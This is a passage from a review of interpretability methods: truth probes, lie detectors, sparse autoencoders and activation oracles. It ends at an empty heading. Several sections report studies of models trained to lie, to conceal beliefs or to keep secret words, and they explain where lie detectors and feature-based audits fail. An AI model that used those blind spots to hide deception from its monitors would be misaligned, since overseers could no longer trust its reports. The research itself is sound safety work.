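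This explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks, since a probe can use an activation that identifies the word to look up its random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure, it would have been the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that the probe alone accounts for success on random tags.

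According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. That seems too strong. Selectivity helps rule out memorisation, but it can't rule out a different property that accompanies the target, such as the pinstripes, because random tags don't accompany anything. It also doesn't show that later layers use the information. Showing that requires an intervention.

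### Truth without labels

"True" is an especially hard concept to find. A probe for it might reveal when a model's output contradicts what the model has learned, or whether the model represents an implanted fact as true. But researchers can label statements only by what they believe to be true. In ordinary data, true statements are also more widely believed, more likely to appear in text and more often the answer someone wanted. Bao and colleagues acknowledge in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) that truth probes probably capture some overlap between fact and common belief.

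In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns and colleagues tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activation for each and rescales the two groups separately, so that the probe can't simply read the last word. It then trains a probe to output a probability for each text, p₊ for the "yes" version and p₋ for the "no" version, by minimising

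(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when one of them is close to 0, and this term stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would be consistent in this way, so a probe with a low loss would probably have found truth.

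Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can be just as consistent as truth. For example, a probe could output p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for every question with an even number of words, and the reverse for every question with an odd number. Both terms of the loss would then be exactly zero, although the probe's outputs would have nothing to do with truth.

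The proof shows that such probes would be optimal, but training might not find them, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, several on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. In one, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about whether a film review was positive. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the trained probes identified the added word perfectly. In another version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Alice's opinion was assigned at random, but the prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copied, so her opinion was a good guide to how the text would continue.

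The reviews' sentiment was still visible in the activations, though less prominent than the distraction. The experiments therefore show that consistency was not enough to pick out the sentiment, not that the model lacked the information. Farquhar and colleagues expect later unsupervised methods to have similar trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

### Truth directions and negated statements

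In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark returned to labelled statements and introduced mass-mean probes. They concluded from probing, visualisations and interventions that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of simple statements linearly. The truth directions they found generalised to new topics and sentence structures.

Levinstein and Herrmann tested Azaria and Mitchell's earlier truth classifiers on negated statements, and the classifiers failed. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Marks and Tegmark took this as a sign that the classifiers may have found something that merely correlated with truth in their training data. For example, a probe might detect that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which would make it right about "Paris is in France" but wrong about "Paris is not in France".

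In 2024 Bürger and colleagues explained this by proposing two directions, one that tracks truth in general and one that reverses when a sentence contains "not". A probe trained only on affirmative sentences can mix the two. Their corrected classifier separated truths from lies with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

Poulis and colleagues found that whether a truth probe handles negation depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on affirmative sentences were nearly perfect on such sentences by layer 4, but their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled negation well. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore doesn't apply to every truth probe, but testing only on affirmative sentences would not have shown which probes it applied to.

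The probes had more trouble with statements that require working something out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these five-city statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. The model's representations partly contained the information, but the direction learned from the easier task didn't recover it. Even for simple facts, asking the model whether a statement was correct, instead of just presenting it, could make the truth direction almost perpendicular to the original.

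### Truth probes on current models

The most recent tests separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with reinforcement learning lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. The true bit and the expected answer are always the same in conversations with allies, so a probe trained on those conversations could be detecting either.

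On rival trials, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. The expected answer is the opposite of the true bit on these trials, so the same scores have an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer. Someone using the probe as a lie detector might have missed this and concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. It may also have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, so the result shows only that the information was available.

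von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as true if it matched what the model says as an ordinary assistant. At first the true answers came from the assistant and the false ones from the character, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test of compliance, the model had to give its answer in square brackets, and the probe had to rank a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", above an incorrect one in the right format, "[11]".

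These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements made under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
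| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column suggests that the four older probes were largely tracking whether the model had followed instructions, although all five would look like usable truth detectors from the first column alone. The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt demanded the wrong answer, so truth and compliance did not always coincide. Its perfect score on the compliance test is therefore unsurprising. Its score with the same character prompt is better evidence that it tracks truth, because its training included no such characters.

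Even so, the known rival properties don't explain all of the probe's errors. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and on two similar tests, one for the likelihood of an answer and one for the beliefs of a character. But it scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. Some other property that von Klinski and colleagues haven't identified must be causing the low score.

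Training on more varied data may help. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, including definitions, logic and facts within fiction. The probes transferred well between these kinds, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to please a user, or when the prompt told it to pretend to be dishonest. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, so a fairly general direction exists, but the probe might still miss a kind of lie that wasn't in its training data.

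The model also might not use the general direction. When Ying and colleagues steered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B along it, the model's preference for correct answers to factual questions fell slightly, while steering along most domain-specific directions raised that preference slightly. The comparison may favour the specific directions, since many of them came from factual datasets. Still, there is so far better evidence that the general direction carries information than that the model uses it.

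Lies that a model learns in training are harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested two probes and a classifier based on word probabilities. Across 31 models with up to a trillion parameters, the detectors were better at detecting instructed lies in more capable models. The researchers then trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and used the models' written reasoning to confirm that they held the belief. Median balanced accuracy was 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained ones; guessing would give 0.5. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

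These failures show that a truth probe detects whatever separated the true examples from the false ones in its training data, and that good results on similar data don't reveal what that was. They don't show that models fail to represent truth, and in several cases another probe could still recover it.

### Concepts nobody looked for

Starting from a human concept also limits what a search can find. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* identifies neurons for concepts such as "cat" by steering, and reports that their activation patterns match human judgements about as well as people match one another. This is evidence that the model organises those concepts much as people do. But the researchers chose the concepts, so the result provides little evidence about how much else the model represents.

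Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as a map from the model's space of activations to a space of human concepts. They accept that the map may fail to explain part of the model's space, and suggest finding concepts automatically as future work. A probe needs labelled examples, and people can't label examples of a category they haven't thought of. If such a category correlates with truth in the training data, a truth probe may detect it, and the researcher will record it as "true".

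## Letting the model supply the units: sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for directions in a model's activations without first picking a concept. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations from a set of recurring directions. Researchers then look at each direction and try to name it. This needs no labelled examples, so it can turn up categories that nobody thought to search for. But the method doesn't name the directions, and some may not have a good name.

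### How the training works

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each has two layers. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature *i*:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ),

where training sets wᵢ and bᵢ, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, plus a constant vector c:

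x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …),

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a charge on every active feature, in proportion to how much it adds to the reconstruction, and λ sets the price. The charge includes the length of each direction because the autoencoder could otherwise avoid it by pairing tiny strengths with very long directions. Some later designs use a fixed budget instead of a charge. A TopK autoencoder, for example, keeps the k strongest features for each activation and sets the rest to zero.

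This loss has no term for readability, so a dictionary of directions that no person could interpret would do as well as a readable one if it rebuilt the activations as accurately with the same sparsity penalty. The method relies on the hope that the model's activations really are sums of a few meaningful directions, in which case those directions should rebuild them with a low penalty. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that a dictionary can be large, sparse and nearly orthogonal without matching anything that people recognise.

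Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token on average, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that were.

### From a direction to a label

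The most famous of these features was number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and found that essentially all of them referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. They then asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well about 1,000 activating examples fitted that description, and it rated the strongly activating ones as highly consistent. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text.

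Next, the researchers intervened by fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum, which, as described earlier, led the model to claim to be the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's responses in general began to focus on the bridge when the feature was turned up. This is good evidence that the direction has something to do with the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does in ordinary use, where it never gets near ten times its maximum.

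The label also fits weaker activations less well, since these included other bridges, tourist attractions and monuments. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical reading posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge most of the time the feature is active, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. According to the discussion under the post, this could matter if later layers combine the bridge feature with one for positive sentiment, because someone who has only interpreted the bridge feature at high strengths won't understand the combination when the bridge feature is weak. One could ignore activations below half of the maximum, but then many tokens might have no interpretable feature left.

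Nobody can inspect millions of features by hand, so researchers have automated the labelling. The original method, from Bills and colleagues in 2023, asked GPT-4 to describe a neuron based on texts that strongly activated it. A second model read the description and predicted the neuron's activation on each token of further texts. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. They also warn that a high score may partly reflect the second model's skill at spotting patterns, and that the descriptions are often too broad.

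A simpler score treats the prediction as a yes-or-no question. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used this version:

1. Collect up to 15 texts that most strongly activate the feature, and ask GPT-4o-mini for a short description.
2. Collect 100 more texts, 50 that activate the feature at various strengths and 50 random ones that don't.
3. Give a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini the description and ask which of the 100 texts activate the feature.
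4. Report the proportion it gets right. Guessing would give 0.5.

This test works well for catching plainly wrong labels, but it may not distinguish between similar ones. Hardly any random texts mention San Francisco, so "San Francisco landmarks" and "the Golden Gate Bridge" could get nearly the same score. For the same reason, the test will rarely include a text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, so the feature could fail to activate on a whole class of examples without lowering the score much.

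### Splitting and absorption

Features miss whole classes of examples, and the training loss helps explain why. Suppose a model has a direction a for words that begin with L and a perpendicular direction b for lions, both of length 1. The activation is a on an ordinary L-word and a + b on "lion", which also begins with L.

A dictionary containing a and b rebuilds both activations exactly, with a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ on "lion". Replacing b with a combined direction, (a + b)/√2, which also has length 1, lets the autoencoder rebuild "lion" from that direction alone at strength √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The penalty on other L-words is λ either way, and the reconstruction is still perfect. An encoder can achieve this by reading the first feature along a − b, which gives 1 on an ordinary L-word and 0 on "lion". The first feature then seems to mean "begins with L" but does not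 activate on "lion".

Researchers call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. Someone using the L-feature to detect words that start with L would catch most of them but get no warning about the ones it misses. The example of the letter L and "lion" comes from a summary of earlier work in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025). *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) cites a recent analysis by Dorrell that derives absorption mathematically from this type of loss.

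In splitting, one concept is spread over several features. *A is for Absorption* (2024) tested this by training probes to recognise a word's first letter from a fixed number of the autoencoder's features. The probe for N did about as well with one feature as with two, but the probe for L did much better with two, which means that no single feature covered the concept. Both splitting and absorption were more common in sparser autoencoders, and absorption was also more common in larger ones. Training a larger autoencoder therefore doesn't solve either problem, and may make absorption worse.

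Absorption is particularly awkward for translation because human concepts come in hierarchies. Tennis rackets have to do with tennis, so a feature for tennis should be active whenever a feature for tennis rackets is. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) tested six types of autoencoder on image models, including several designed to produce hierarchies. The study used 500,000 images to find features that were usually active when a more specific one was, and linked each such pair as parent and child. It used another 500,000 images to check how the linked features behaved.

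In an ordinary TopK autoencoder trained on CLIP, a model that links images with text, about a third of the features already formed a sensible hierarchy. Most of the hierarchies were only two levels deep, but one design, which reconstructs each activation at several levels of sparsity, had over 1,100 features at the third level or below. Another design fixed the hierarchy in advance, but its child features tended to be more abstract than their parents or to have no clear meaning.

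Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form of absorption. Even when the parent and child features were both active, the parent tended to be weaker when the child was stronger, so a strong "tennis racket" feature would tend to accompany a weak "tennis" feature. They suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with more consistent hierarchies might be more useful, although sparsity was meant to make the features readable.

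In one of their examples, a general feature in CLIP covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. The label "pool" fits all of these reasonably well but can still mislead, because the word has several meanings. CLIP probably groups these things, which people keep apart, because it learned from captions.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

If a model had one true set of features and the method found it, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting values. The features have no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm to pair them across the two autoencoders, making the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vector and matching by decoder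 direction gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means two directions are identical, and 0 means they are at right angles).

Two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small model, had about 32,000 features each and shared 42% of their features. Two trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

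Some of the unshared features were very readable, although on average they had worse label scores than the shared ones. One run produced a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a label score of 0.865. The closest match in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second autoencoder would have had no sign that the citation feature was missing.

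The model may have far more features than either dictionary can hold, so that each run collects a different sample. If the samples were random, larger dictionaries should overlap more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less. This explanation could still hold if every run finds the common features and the runs differ on the rare ones, which make up more of a large dictionary. Alternatively, there may be many equally good ways to divide up the activations, with the starting point determining which one the training reaches. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this second explanation, and they recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up activation space, not as a list of the features the model uses.

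Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty in the loss agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies had reported over 90% agreement for smaller dictionaries trained with such a penalty on GPT-2. Longer training also increased agreement. But Costa and Tolooshams, writing in September 2026, still count instability between runs among the method's known limits.

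### Comparisons with random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so disagreement between runs can't show which dictionary is right. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model.

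When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs recovered almost none of them. One of those three learned directions close to only 3 of the 3,200 features, though it accounted for about 67% of the variance. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, but Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic data to be even harder.

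They then used a real model, Gemma-2-2B, to compare ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and the second did the same with the encoder's. The third let the decoder's directions change, but only while keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Besides reconstruction and label scores, they measured how well a single feature could predict a concept such as sentiment, and how well the features supported precise edits. For example, an edit might swap the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" so that the model places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French.

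| Measure | Ordinary autoencoder | Handicapped autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variance accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These headline results are less damaging than they look, because the reconstruction figure comes from the third version, whose directions are less random than they sound and had plenty of room to learn. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by about 37°. That is enough to give it a similarity of 0.6 to a target it started at right angles to, whereas unrelated directions in a space of this size (2,304 dimensions) typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

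The versions with parts fixed completely are a cleaner test, and they did worse. With fixed decoder directions, the share of variance explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of the features had a label score above 0.7. But if readability were a sign of having found something real, features with randomly chosen triggers should not be readable at all. Similarly, annotators in the BERT study saw themes in random directions. Some features in a large enough dictionary will also match a given concept by luck, and the concept-prediction score with fixed random directions was sometimes as high as that of an ordinary autoencoder.

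Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method. That seems right, because an ordinary autoencoder may have found real structure even though these four scores can't establish it. Chiaburu and colleagues reached a compatible result for image models, where the standard measures of interpretability didn't correlate with one another or with an automatic label score that they had checked against human judgements.

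### Checking features against human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, looked for a measure that would detect the difference. They used bird photographs in which people had marked attributes such as breast pattern. For each attribute, they searched for up to three features that were active together on the photographs showing it. They allowed more than one because of splitting. "Striped belly", for instance, might be divided between a feature for stripes and a feature for bellies.

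A match like this could be a coincidence, or the feature could be responding to something that usually accompanies the attribute. So they used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as the same bird in the same pose with a plain breast and then a spotted one. Between the first picture and the second, the features matched to "plain" should switch off and those matched to "spotted" should switch on. They counted each switch on as +1 and each switch off as −1, and averaged the changes over all the pairs for each set of features. They then subtracted the average for the removed attribute from the average for the added one, so a perfect dictionary would score 1 − (−1) = 2.

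Untrained autoencoders scored close to zero on this test, and trained ones scored clearly higher. Several existing measures hardly distinguished the two, and an untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on one of them. The edited pictures are therefore some of the better evidence that training finds features people would recognise. But a completely untrained autoencoder is easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' partly trained ones, and nobody seems to have run this test on those.

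The results also count against very large dictionaries. Klotz and colleagues tried sizes from 128 to 4,096 features. In TopK autoencoders trained on the bird photographs, the match with human annotations kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the score on edited pictures peaked early and then fell sharply. The extra features apparently matched the annotations without responding to the attribute itself. At every size, the match also stayed well below a linear probe's on the same activations, so the activations contained information that the dictionary had not collected into a few features.

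### Detecting and steering with features

The comparison with probes matters because many researchers hoped to use SAE features for practical work, such as monitoring a model for a concept or changing its behavior. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two Gemma-2 models, with 500 concepts for each of four layers.

For detection, a method had to tell texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't, including some that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method pushed it towards a concept. Another model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which a single low score pulls down sharply. An answer with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but an answer with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0. A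 model that talked fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignored the instruction would therefore score 0.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering, and finetuning came second. Methods such as the mass-mean probe, which is just the difference between two averages, were best at detecting concepts. SAEs were not competitive on either task, and the mass-mean probe beat them on both.

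The test put the SAEs at a disadvantage, so the comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the automatic labels of the SAE features, then trained the competing methods on 144 labelled examples of each concept. The SAEs had to use the feature that carried the label. If the label was wrong, the feature failed the test, even if another feature in the dictionary would have passed.

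Better selection seems to help. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) argues that SAEs steer well if one selects the right features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and rename the features and came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters. This shows that the dictionary already contained useful directions. But relying on labelled data removes part of the method's appeal, since anyone with labelled examples of a concept could train a probe or a steering vector directly.

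Choosing features by a simple ranking isn't enough. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared several ways of ranking features by their apparent importance to a task. Under every ranking, using more of the top-ranked features failed to improve steering steadily, because beyond some point the added features had little effect or pushed the wrong way. Similarly, in Munigety's experiment on GPT-2, the features that responded most selectively to a name tended to have the weakest effects.

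### Finding what nobody was looking for

In all these comparisons, the researcher already knows the concept. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that such comparisons are the wrong test. It accepts that SAEs may be worse than simpler methods at acting on known concepts, but says their strength is finding unknown ones. An auditor could use them to look for an unsuspected property that biases a model's decisions, and a medical researcher could look for one that predicts an illness.

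This defence is reasonable and holds up against most of the criticism above. A researcher can treat an SAE feature as a hypothesis and test it by other means. If a feature suggests that a hiring model responds to some unexpected detail in a CV, an auditor can write pairs of CVs that differ only in that detail and compare the model's decisions. It then doesn't matter much whether another run would have produced the same feature. The Texas experiment worked similarly. Its features came from a close relative of the SAE, and the evidence for them came from interventions on the original model.

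But the defence doesn't justify concluding that a model lacks a concept because the dictionary has no feature for it. An auditor who finds no feature for deception has learned little, since another run might have found one, the feature might be too rare for the autoencoder to recover, or deception might be split among features with harmless labels.

The "unknown" properties in these examples are also ones that people had not suspected but would understand as soon as someone pointed them out. The usual procedure keeps a feature if a language model can describe it in a short phrase and a second model can use that phrase to predict when the feature is active. A feature that stood for something people have no concept of and a meaningless mixture of familiar features would both score poorly, and most researchers would discard them.

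## Models trained to describe activations in sentences

A list of labels for the features in an activation leaves out how those features fit together, so researchers have tried training language models, called verbalisers, to describe the whole activation in sentences. People can read these descriptions directly, and verbalisers can use any words in ordinary language. But because they are language models, they can also write fluent descriptions that are false.

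### Activation oracles

One kind of verbaliser answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by finetuning a copy of the model they wanted to study. A prompt for this copy, the oracle, might be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks after the layer number are placeholders for three of the original model's activations, for example from a film review.

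The oracle runs its first two layers on this prompt as usual. Then, at each placeholder, the researchers add one activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The formula rescales v to the length of h before adding the two, so the oracle receives the activation's direction but not its length. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then h has length 5, v shrinks to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). The later layers process the sum like any other residual stream, and the oracle writes its answer.

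The oracles were trained on about a million examples. In some, the original model was told to adopt a personality, such as a pirate's, and the oracle had to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?" Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true. In the rest, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the ones the activations were taken from. This last task needs no labels, so it can use any text.

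The researchers could have worked out all these answers from a text they already had. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on information that existed only in a model's weights. Other researchers had finetuned 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B to play a guessing game, each giving hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original Gemma, named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The scores were closer, at 59% and 52%, on a task where a different model followed a coded instruction and concealed it. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than having the model continue a text that begins "The secret is", which requires no access to activations.

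Another test is closer to the problem of implanting knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues finetuned models on generated biographies and interviews about 100 invented people, each with a favourite food, a favourite sport and so on. They then gave the finetuned model only a person's name and asked the oracle for a detail such as the person's favourite food. The oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time for the open models, up from about 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

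The oracles may not be the only cause of these low scores. The finetuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. The models may have learned each fact in a form that appears in their activations only when they are asked certain questions.

The oracles also often guess when they have little evidence, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Nothing in the answer distinguishes a guess from a successful reading.

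### Concepts that an oracle fails to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on a particular finetuned model is not the best at reading that model. They finetuned copies of Qwen3-8B on the guessing game with five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag and book) and trained further oracles on the copies' activations.

| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named exactly |
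|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for copies that trained only on the game and learned to give helpful hints. Every oracle did worse on copies that learned to refuse questions about the secret, and the differences were smaller.

The blind spot is specific to one word. Bersia and Gaintseva also finetuned a model with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". The oracle from the "leaf" copy gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle from the "moon" copy did the reverse. A linear probe on the oracle's own late activations still identified the missing word far more often than chance, so the word was lost between those activations and the oracle's answer. Undoing the oracle's finetuning in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word.

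A likely reason is that the secret word leaves a trace in most of the copy's activations, whatever the correct answer to the training question. Since the trace doesn't help the oracle answer, the oracle learns to ignore it. If so, the same could happen to a developer who implants a fact in a model, trains an oracle on the modified model and asks the oracle whether the fact is there. Training the oracle on the original model seems safer. The experiment covers one model and five words, but it shows that an oracle can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations.

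### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle also needs someone to think of the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that needs no question. One model, the verbaliser, writes an open-ended description of an activation, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The description counts as good if the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Chalnev independently developed a closely related method.

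The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation h replacing one token's vector, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to and including the one h came from. It processes the description, and a learned matrix and constant vector convert its activation at the last token into ĥ, a reconstruction of h. The training objective is to minimise the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

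Exact copies make a poor starting point because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and recorded the activation at the last token of each. They then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read each shortened text and list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list.

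Claude was not given the activations, so at this stage the verbaliser learns to reproduce Claude's guesses about what they contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, the two parts train together. The reconstructor is trained by regression, with the verbaliser's descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbaliser is trained by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and descriptions that give lower reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If four descriptions give errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely.

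Nothing in this reward favours readable English. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the training also penalises the verbaliser for moving away from the next-word probabilities it had after the warm start. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q), where p is a word's current probability, q is its earlier one, and the average is weighted by p. Suppose the verbaliser used to choose evenly between two words and now picks one of them 90% of the time. The divergence is

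0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

The penalty would be zero if the probabilities had not changed, so it preserves the writing style of the warm start, but it does nothing to make the descriptions true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄ and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The warm start typically gave values of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. The training is expensive. For Gemma-3-27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

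The descriptions also became more informative during training, as measured by five tests where the researchers knew what the activation should contain. Some gains were small, such as the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 going from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

### Hidden codes and false claims

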